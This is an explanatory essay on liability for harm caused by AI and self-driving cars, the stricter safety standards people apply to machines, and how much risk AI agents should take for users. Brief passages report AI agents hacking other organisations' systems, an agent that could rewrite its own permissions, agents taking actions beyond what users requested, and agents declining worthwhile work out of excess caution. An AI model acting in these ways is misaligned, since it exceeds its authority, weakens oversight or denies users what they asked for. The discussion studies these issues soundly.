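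Both figures come from only 74 people. Even if each judgement had come from a different person, the true rate of proportional leakage could plausibly be from 19% to 37%. Some of the changes may also have been second thoughts, which the study can't rule out because no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list. All the participants had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors have varied educations and discuss the case.

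None of the four cases had a version with a human in the AI's place, such as a technician who deleted the shop's data, so the experiment cannot show a double standard. If the technician could not be sued, people might likewise shift some fault to the victim or the user.

### What this could cost the victim

Under the most common American rule, victims lose compensation in proportion to their own fault. The author would therefore receive at most $75,000 under Juror C's answer, compared with $90,000 under Juror A's.

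Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either defendant, so the author could lose much more if the user had no money.

| If the user cannot pay | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Juror A | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Juror B | $47,000 | $88,000 |
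| Juror C | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors blame the victim for the AI's share of the fault. A small AI company that was only 1% at fault might also have to pay for nearly all of the harm.

Jurors might also exploit such a rule by finding an innocent company 1% at fault so that the victim gets paid. The third phase tested for this with four rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payment. Participants who learned about one of these rules moved the fault they assigned across its threshold in 10 of 258 judgements (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) for participants who learned only about rules without thresholds.

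One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep his compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Such cases were rare, and none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. But the results are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that joint and several liability would change the outcome in about 7% of cases.

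### Is the AI more like an employee or a product?

Courts already hold some defendants responsible for other people's fault. Employers, for example, are generally liable for harm their employees cause at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer jointly and severally liable.

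If the AI counts as the company's employee, its 15% share goes to the company, as in Juror A's answer. But in the data-loss case, the AI was fixing the restaurant's website on the owner's instructions. The owner therefore resembles an employer at least as much as the company that built the AI does, and on that view the AI's share would go to the owner. The comparison with an employee is clearer when a company uses an agent for its own business, such as ordering stock. Employer liability would then stop the company from escaping responsibility by replacing a worker with software.

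Product liability law more clearly holds the company that made the AI responsible. Strict product liability requires a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The American judge Roger Traynor made a classic argument for this rule in 1944, that the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products released from 9 December 2026, and can make several companies jointly and severally liable for the same damage. Victims must still show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if an agent usually works well but occasionally makes a bad decision. The rules also don't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so they would not help the owner of the electronics shop.

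According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American state has made AI companies strictly liable in this way. Colorado has passed a narrower law, in force from January 2027, that covers claims of discrimination in important decisions influenced by automated systems. It holds developers and deployers each responsible in proportion to their fault.

### How real cases have turned out

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had Autopilot, and McGee admitted he had been distracted by his phone. In August 2025, a jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

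That split resembles the results of Awad and colleagues, whose participants blamed the human more when a driver and a machine both made mistakes. But Tesla was ordered to pay more than McGee's share of the damages. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, according to the American law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee's 67% would have been about $86 million, but he had already settled with the victims. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

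The verdict therefore gives little support to the worry that juries will let manufacturers off lightly when a driver is also at fault. It is only one case, though, and the jury was judging Tesla's conduct as well as the car's performance. The victims' lawyers argued, for example, that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Jurors also tend to hold companies to a higher standard than individuals, according to research by Valerie Hans that Nguyen and colleagues cite, so some of the jury's harshness may have been towards Tesla as a corporation rather than towards automation.

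Tesla may not have to pay the full amount. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. An appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

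People who rely on an AI's advice have had to answer for the result themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* reports that American judges have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on such advice. In the paper's experiment, participants punished selfish behavior less when the selfish person had been advised to be selfish than when that person had received no advice. Bad advice seems to be a partial excuse, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

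Sometimes there is no outside user to blame. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's agents did so during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. In such a case, a jury that could not blame the AI could blame only the company or the victim.

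## Is a stricter standard for machines a bias or a reasonable demand?

A stricter standard for machines can be either a bias or a reasonable demand. Someone who knows that a machine is safer than a person, and still insists on the person, accepts extra harm for little benefit. But people seldom know how safe a new machine is. Most good reasons for being stricter with it come from that uncertainty, so they weaken as evidence of its safety accumulates.

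### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The case against a stricter standard is simplest when both risks are known. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance and self-driving cars would cause 80. A regulator who bans the cars until they would cause only 25 accepts 20 extra deaths every time people drive that distance.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2017 how many deaths such a delay could cause. They compared allowing self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

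| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about half a million more deaths in this comparison. The researchers also varied how fast the cars improve, how fast people buy them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. The 10% policy saved more lives under every combination they tried in the long term, and under nearly all of them in the short term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

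Very little of this benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer. When they cover 1% of American miles, a 10% improvement prevents only about 37 of roughly 37,000 deaths a year. The early launch saves more lives because people replace their cars slowly, and because Kalra and Groves assumed self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, the self-driving cars are already about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late launch.

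Self-driving cars may depend less on wide use to improve than they do in the model. Waymo has cut injury crashes by about four fifths with its own taxis in a limited number of cities, without first selling millions of cars that were barely safer than the average human driver. If developers can improve their cars this much on a small scale, delaying wide use causes fewer deaths than the model predicts. It still causes some, because each year of delay postpones the time when most cars on the road are safe.

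An early launch also needs willing customers, and few Americans in Shariff and colleagues' first survey said they would ride in a car that was only 10% safer than average. Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, but RAND says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

### Betrayal by a safety device

People sometimes accept a higher total risk to avoid being harmed by something meant to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff named this betrayal aversion in 2003. Suppose 10,000 people threatened by a deadly disease can all receive one of two vaccines.

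| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths caused by the vaccine | 0 | 1 |
| Total deaths | 200 | 101 |

Someone who chooses A because they fear a vaccine will kill them nearly doubles their chance of dying. This choice makes sense only if a death caused by the vaccine is more than 100 times as bad as a death from the disease.

Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, defended such preferences against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had treated them as a moral rule of thumb that can lead to mistakes. A betrayal may well be worse than an ordinary misfortune, since it also damages trust in the things people depend on for protection, but it is hard to believe that it is 100 times worse.

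Later experiments by the same two researchers also make the preference look less considered. *Safety First?* found that people chose the safer option more often when they saw the risks displayed visually or were choosing for someone else. Someone who has thought carefully about how bad a betrayal is should not change their mind after seeing a picture of the same risks.

Airbags are a real example of the choice. They had killed 320 people by 2009, but frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Engineers responded to the deaths by redesigning airbags to be less dangerous to passengers, which was better than removing them.

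Betrayal aversion can make people less tolerant of risks from humans as well as from machines. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) asked people in six countries how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a risk. Participants were less willing to take it when another person, rather than chance, would decide the outcome, even though the payoffs and probabilities were the same. A passenger might therefore feel more betrayed by a careless taxi driver than by a faulty car. But if a company sells its car as a safety improvement, people may see a crash as a broken promise.

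More evidence about safety would not lessen the feeling of betrayal, so that feeling could be a permanent reason for stricter standards for machines, but it justifies at most a small extra margin of safety.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Uncertainty about a machine's risk is a better reason to be strict. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so the risk of human driving is well known, but a new self-driving car has almost no record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive before anyone could conclude that they rarely kill people.

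They started from the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or F = 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with exactly this death rate has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a car with a perfect record is no more dangerous than human drivers, this probability must be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

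This distance is a minimum, because the cars would have to drive further if there were even one death. The table shows the distances for deaths and more common harms, all with 95% confidence.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the harm never happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
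| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars cannot prove before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars cause few deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A regulator who demands such proof before release is in effect banning the cars.

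Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles by June 2026. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result.

The distance needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than people falls quickly if they are much safer, but it also becomes harder to calculate because there are so few deaths to count. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates and similar ones for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Under the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events better, cars that caused 80% fewer deaths would need to drive about 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer than people. Kalra and Paddock's simpler formula would give only about 180 million.

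Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Up to March 2026, Waymo counted about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the roughly 50 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it doesn't settle the death rate, because human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance at the national rate.

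Uncertainty therefore justifies a stricter standard only until a system has a long record, but that period can start again when the system or its conditions change. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, leave out freeways, and come from cities with little snow. A major update or a move to a snowy city makes the old record less informative. An AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months might never build up a long record.

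Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that change with the evidence. Regulators would begin with pilot programmes, review the results on a fixed schedule, and revise the safety requirements accordingly.

### Copies that fail together

Two fleets can have the same average risk but very different worst cases. Suppose the cars in one fleet crash independently and cause about ten deaths a year. The cars in the other never crash in normal use, but they share a software fault that has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people in one day. The second fleet also averages ten deaths a year.

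The second fleet has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a death. If it does, its record will look much better than the first fleet's, although the average risk is the same. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats each mile as a separate test, so it would not detect a fault of this kind. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a serious new cause of crashes, and an attack on shared software could affect a whole fleet at once.

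A thousand deaths in one day may also be worse than the same number spread over a century, because hospitals could not treat so many injured people at once.

This argument holds as long as the cars share software, however many miles they drive. But it supports safeguards for the fleet more than it supports requiring a lower crash rate for each car, because making ordinary crashes five times rarer would do little to prevent a rare shared fault. For example, a company could install updates on a few cars first and make sure it can stop the whole fleet quickly, and a city could license more than one company.

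Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every car, while human drivers each have to learn separately. The argument isn't a double standard, because it applies equally to people who would all make the same mistake.

### Consent, punishment and remorse

A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with either self-driving cars or human drivers. If a self-driving car replaces an equally dangerous driver, her risk stays the same, so her lack of consent is no reason to demand that the car be safer than the driver.

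Consent matters more during testing, when a company exposes people to an unknown risk to develop a product it hopes to sell. It also matters if a fleet protects its passengers but endangers others, for example by causing fewer injuries overall while hitting more cyclists. Waymo's cars don't seem to shift risk this way. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Lack of consent is always a reason to check the risk to each group and give residents a say, but it supports stricter safety levels only while the risk is unknown.

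A machine also cannot be punished or feel remorse. Guilt and fear of prison presumably make people drive more carefully, but human accident rates already include this benefit. Americans still caused 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Once the risks of human and machine driving are both known, demanding extra safety from a car because it feels no fear or guilt would count the same advantage twice.

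The threat of punishment gives a person a reason to be careful, so we have reason to expect some care from them before the risks are known. A company that could lose its permit or a large lawsuit has a similar reason to make its cars safe.

Victims may also want someone to be punished and to show remorse. Better safety data can't satisfy that wish, so this difference between a person and a machine is permanent. It is a good reason to make companies clearly liable, but a poor reason to prefer a more dangerous driver, because few families would accept a higher chance of losing someone in order to have a person to punish.

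### Is the average driver too low a bar?

The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock use. A self-driving car slightly safer than average could therefore be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

These figures also limit how much extra safety the argument can justify. If sobriety would prevent every crash involving alcohol, the fatal crash rate would fall to about 59% of its present level, and a self-driving car would have to be about 1.7 times as safe as today's average to match that rate. If all three factors were removed and they never overlapped, it would have to be about 2.2 times as safe. Both numbers are probably too high because, as Kalra and Paddock warn, a factor may be present without causing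 the crash, and one crash can involve several factors.

Roughly twice as safe as average is much less than the four or ten times that the stricter policies in the RAND model require.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A sober person choosing between driving and taking a driverless taxi should compare the taxi with their own driving, provided they don't overrate their own skill. A regulator who wants to reduce deaths should use the average of all drivers, because self-driving cars will replace some drunk drivers too.

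Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, partly because it is hard to estimate how many miles impaired people drive. When it tests how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with a stricter standard, an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger.

This reason for a higher standard is permanent, but it is not a double standard, because people also apply it to the human drivers they hire. Few would hire a chauffeur who sometimes drove drunk, even if his crash rate matched the national average.

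### When the public's reaction is itself a risk

Every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. None of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year received as much coverage, according to *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017). The researchers warn that overreactions to crashes could scare away customers, push politicians to pass suffocating restrictions, or lead juries to award damages that make the business unaffordable.

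Kalra shares this concern. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life. She therefore thinks the right standard is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, although her model favours an early launch.

The two RAND scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash must be to justify waiting. Suppose an early launch saves 1.1 million lives if the public tolerates it but none if a backlash ends the technology for good, while a late launch is certain to save 580,000. The early launch then saves more lives on average unless the chance of a permanent backlash is above about 47%.

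Experience so far suggests that the chance is lower, because one company's failure did not end the technology. Cruise's driverless service ended after its San Francisco crash, but Waymo's kept growing.

The risk of a backlash is a temporary reason for caution, because it should fade as people get used to self-driving cars. A company can sensibly plan for a backlash even if the public's reaction is biased. Shariff and colleagues suggest reducing the overreaction by preparing people for crashes and describing the cars as improving rather than perfect.

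### How to tell a bias from doubt

Most experiments state that a machine and a person are equally safe, but participants may not believe it. Suppose a woman reads that a self-driving car is as safe as the average driver. She thinks there is a 70% chance that this is true and a 30% chance that the car is three times as dangerous. On average, she expects the car to carry 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the risk of the human driver. If she wants the car's stated risk to be lower before she will ride, she may be holding the car and the driver to the same standard.

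An experiment's wording can make a safety claim about human drivers easier to believe than one about self-driving cars. In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues told the human-driver group to imagine that Uber and Lyft calculated each driver's safety from data collected by the driver's car. The other group read only that the companies had begun to offer self-driving cars, with no explanation of how their safety was measured. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because the human-driver group had better evidence of safety.

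Other studies have measured something close to belief in the stated risk figures. Liu and colleagues found lower trust in their taxi experiment, which is consistent with doubt about the figures. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked only people who had seen no risk figures to estimate the drones' risk, so these estimates cannot show whether the other participants believed the figures.

In the forecasting experiments, some people chose the human even though they thought the algorithm was as good or better. These choices are the clearest signs of bias, because doubt about the algorithm's performance cannot easily explain them. But little was at stake in the experiments, and the German survey suggests that such a bias is not universal.

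A better experiment would vary the strength of the evidence. Some participants would read a manufacturer's claim that its car is as safe as a human driver, while others would read that independent researchers had confirmed this over several billion miles. Everyone would estimate how often the car crashes and say whether they would ride in it. If only the participants given weaker evidence judged the car more strictly than a human driver, the stricter standard probably came from doubt about the car's safety.

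Any remaining gap might still come from a reasonable worry, such as many cars failing together. The researchers could test this by describing a taxi company whose human drivers had all learned the same faulty manoeuvre. If participants accepted those drivers but rejected an equally safe fleet of self-driving cars, they would be applying a double standard that neither doubt nor shared failure could explain.

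## How much risk should an AI agent take on someone's behalf?

Even a company that knows exactly how reliable its AI agent is must decide which risks the agent should take. People with the same tastes and information can reasonably choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, describes two diners who prefer a popular restaurant that takes no bookings to a mediocre one that does. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance, and the other books the mediocre restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not tell which restaurant either diner would choose.

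### A gamble that pays on average

Suppose a shop's AI agent can order from two suppliers. The dependable one brings a guaranteed profit of $100. The cheaper one has a 95% chance of delivering, which would bring a profit of $120, but if it doesn't deliver, the shop loses $200. Its expected profit is 0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 200 = $104. A risk-neutral agent compares only expected profits, so it chooses the cheaper supplier.

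Many shop owners would choose the dependable one. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows for such caution even if every dollar matters equally to the owner. It starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting it. For a cautious owner, the weight might be the square of that probability:

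−200 + 0.95² × 320 = 88.8

The $320 is the difference between losing $200 and making $120. Squaring the probability of success has the same effect as raising the chance of failure from 5% to 9.75%. The gamble is then worth only $88.80 to this owner, so she wants the agent to refuse it. A less risk-averse owner would also want it to refuse, as long as her exponent was above about 1.26.

This kind of caution is common. In one set of lottery experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were averse to risk. Defenders of standard expected utility theory consider it irrational, partly because people who are cautious in this way tend to do worse in the long run.

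### One shop or ten thousand

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an AI agent that takes a risk stands in for the individual user or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

Thoma illustrates the difference with a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. She thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 such emergencies is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. For the designer, always choosing the certain rescue looks far too cautious.

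The same reasoning applies to the suppliers, but only over many orders. The table compares always using the cheaper supplier with always using the dependable one, assuming each order succeeds or fails independently.

| Number of orders | Average extra profit | Chance of making less than with the dependable supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 5% |
| 100 | $400 | 23% |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | Less than one in 10 million |

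Over 10,000 orders, the cheaper supplier gains a company $40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $7,000, so the company is almost certain to end up ahead. But a shop that places 100 orders with that supplier is more likely to end up behind than one that places a single order, because seven failures are enough to cancel the gain.

If a shared fault made all 10,000 orders fail together, the policy would have a 5% chance of losing $2 million. It would still earn $40,000 more on average than the certain $1 million from the dependable supplier, but a designer who squared probabilities would value it at only $888,000 and reject it. If the orders failed independently, the same designer would value the policy at about $1,036,000 and accept it. A designer who controls many agents therefore has a reason to be nearly neutral towards risk only if the agents' failures are mostly independent.

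The 10,000 orders may also belong to 10,000 different shops. About 9,500 owners would then make an extra $20, but the other 500 would end up $300 worse off than with the dependable supplier, and the average gain would not make up for their loss.

Insurance could remove this conflict. If the company charged $16 an order and paid $320 to each shop whose order failed, every shop would make $104, which even the most cautious owner should prefer to $100. But this works only if money can make up for the loss and the company can afford to pay when many orders fail at once.

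Thoma sees drawbacks to both answers to the moral proxy problem. Designing agents to follow each user's attitude to risk respects reasonable disagreement, but it can produce results that are almost certainly worse overall. Designing them to follow the designer's attitude gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and exposes users to gambles they would have refused. She also doubts that users and designers can simply share responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame either for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

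### Copying the user or offering a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets each tool's attitude to risk, and the user chooses among them, much as savers choose among investment funds.

Whether an agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends partly on why the user cares about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and wins. If the client is cautious only because she wants to have enough money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that an agent that writes emails in someone's name should act as that person would, but they are less sure about agents that people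 use only to get results.

In an intermediate design, an agent might copy its user's attitude to risk within limits, or start from a default that the user can partly adjust. On balance, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* favours a menu of tools, because some users are reckless and because attitudes to risk are hard to measure accurately. The same person can seem cautious or bold depending on the method of measurement, the size of the stakes and the subject. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks in different areas, such as health and money, correlate at only about 0.5.

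The report suggests that an agent start by asking users how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI travel agent could get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour, but only for travel.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an agent could learn more from people's choices than from their instructions. They asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions. Just two earlier choices could be as useful as the instructions.

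However, the agent predicted 65% of the choices correctly even with no information about the person, so learning about the person added at most nine percentage points. The new lotteries were also very similar to the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could use someone's choices in one area, such as restaurant bookings, to decide how to invest her pension.

People may also be poor judges of how well an agent represents them. When one source of information worked better than the other, only 56% of participants chose the better one for their agent, which was not significantly different from chance. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that people who misjudge how closely an AI's choices match their own preferences can end up worse off than they would be without the AI.

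### How people decide for others

Human advisers, doctors and parents also take risks for other people, so their behaviour might suggest how cautious an agent should be. On average, people do not take clearly more or less risk for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, found no overall difference across 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found little or no average difference.

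What the decision is about matters more. People tend to choose more boldly for others where society admires risk-taking. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this reverses for physical safety, where society admires caution. When people choose medical treatment for someone else rather than for themselves, they are more likely to accept a treatment that prevents a deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death.

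Human practice therefore gives little support to a general rule that agents should be more cautious than the people they act for, but more support to extra caution about health and safety. Even there, caution can mean accepting a treatment or refusing it, depending on which danger the decision-maker has in mind.

### The cost of too much caution

Under Buchak's principle, an agent that doesn't know its user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She imagines a driver who takes other people to work and discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired. Thoma finds this principle attractive for agents that don't know their users' attitudes.

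Clatterbuck and colleagues object that favoring caution means treating a loss as more serious than a missed gain of the same size. A client also has grounds for complaint when an adviser invests too cautiously. They reproduce an investment firm's calculation of what $10,000 invested in 1970 would have become by 2014.

| Portfolio | Final value | Largest loss along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
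| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Neither the conservative portfolio nor the aggressive one is a safe default when an agent doesn't know the user's plans. The conservative portfolio would have cost a patient investor about half a million dollars, while the aggressive one would have badly hurt someone who had to sell at the worst time.

Calling a choice "safe" can also obscure the harm it does. In Thoma's rescue case, the safe choice leaves the victims of the second accident without help. Over 100 such emergencies, always making the safe choice would save 50 fewer people on average than always gambling, even though it would save someone every time.

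Companies may be slow to notice that an agent is too cautious, because shop owners don't complain about orders the agent never placed as they do about failed ones. In the supplier example, excessive caution costs each shop only $4 an order on average, too little for any owner to notice. A company could detect the problem by recording the gambles its agent declines, estimating what they would have earned, and occasionally letting the agent take a few when the possible losses are small.

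Refusing a gamble also doesn't always prevent someone from taking it. If the agent won't use the cheaper supplier, the owner may place the order herself. If she is worse than the agent at spotting unreliable suppliers and her orders fail 8% of the time, her average profit is $94.40, less than she would have averaged with either of the agent's choices.

### Irreversible harm and harm to other people

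Suppose the shop can get most of its money back when the cheaper supplier fails, so it makes $80 instead of losing $200. The gamble is then worth $118 on average, and $116.10 to the cautious owner, who squares probabilities. Both the cautious and the risk-neutral owner would take it. If mistakes are easy to undo, an agent doesn't need to know precisely how its user feels about risk.

Irreversible harm is a better reason for caution, especially if the agent can wait. An agent can put off deleting files until tomorrow, but it may not be able to recover them once they're deleted.

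Irreversibility is a weaker reason for caution when every option could do permanent harm. Thoma describes a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A cautious person might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

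In Thoma's cases, the risk falls on people other than the agent's users, which weakens the argument for following the user's attitude to risk. Thoma notes that overruling someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. A passenger may decide how much she minds being late, but not how much danger pedestrians should face so that she arrives on time. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that by following the user's attitude to risk, an agent could turn a cautious preference into reckless behaviour. For example, a self-driving car might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit for a user who hates being late.

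Counting harm to others can change the decision even for a risk-neutral agent. If each failed order also cost one of the shop's customers $100, the cheaper supplier would bring an average benefit of 0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 300 = $99, which is less than the dependable supplier's $100. The shop's owner would still gain on average by choosing the cheaper supplier, so the company that offers the agent needs to set a limit that users cannot change.

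### When an agent should ask first

Most people seem to want an agent to do much of the work but leave them the final say on some decisions. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience using AI about 45 everyday tasks. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving mental or physical health. In written answers, they often wanted the AI to do large parts of a task while a person oversaw it or had final authority.

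Whether people want to approve an agent's action beforehand depends on the action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students, participants wanted to approve actions that were both irreversible and visible to other people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners decided whether to give an agent permission based on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running.

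*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing one file there, and then no longer need to ask.

Asking a person for approval helps only if they notice the problem. Suppose the shop owner reviews every order from the cheaper supplier and can switch to the dependable one. If she spots every order that would fail, her review adds 0.05 × 300 = $15 to the average profit. If she spots 60% of them, it adds $9, and if she approves everything, it adds nothing. The agent should ask only if her time costs less than her review adds.

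People approve many actions that they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an imaginary agent for a day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

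The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Judging by the published figures, they blocked about 40% of these actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for the AI model. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the third group's rules.

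The participants had no real money or files at stake, so they may have been less careful. But the result suggests that a company cannot make an agent safe just by having it ask for permission. If almost no user would want an action, banning the agent from taking it would protect people better than having it ask.

Frequent questions are also tiring. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when to interrupt a long task, based on how long people take to check the agent's work and how much they would have to redo after a mistake. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred occasional checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with occasional checks.

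Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seem to move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. According to a summary by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests they were still watching for trouble. But Salerno and colleagues warn that people who keep approving an agent's requests may be doing so out of fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

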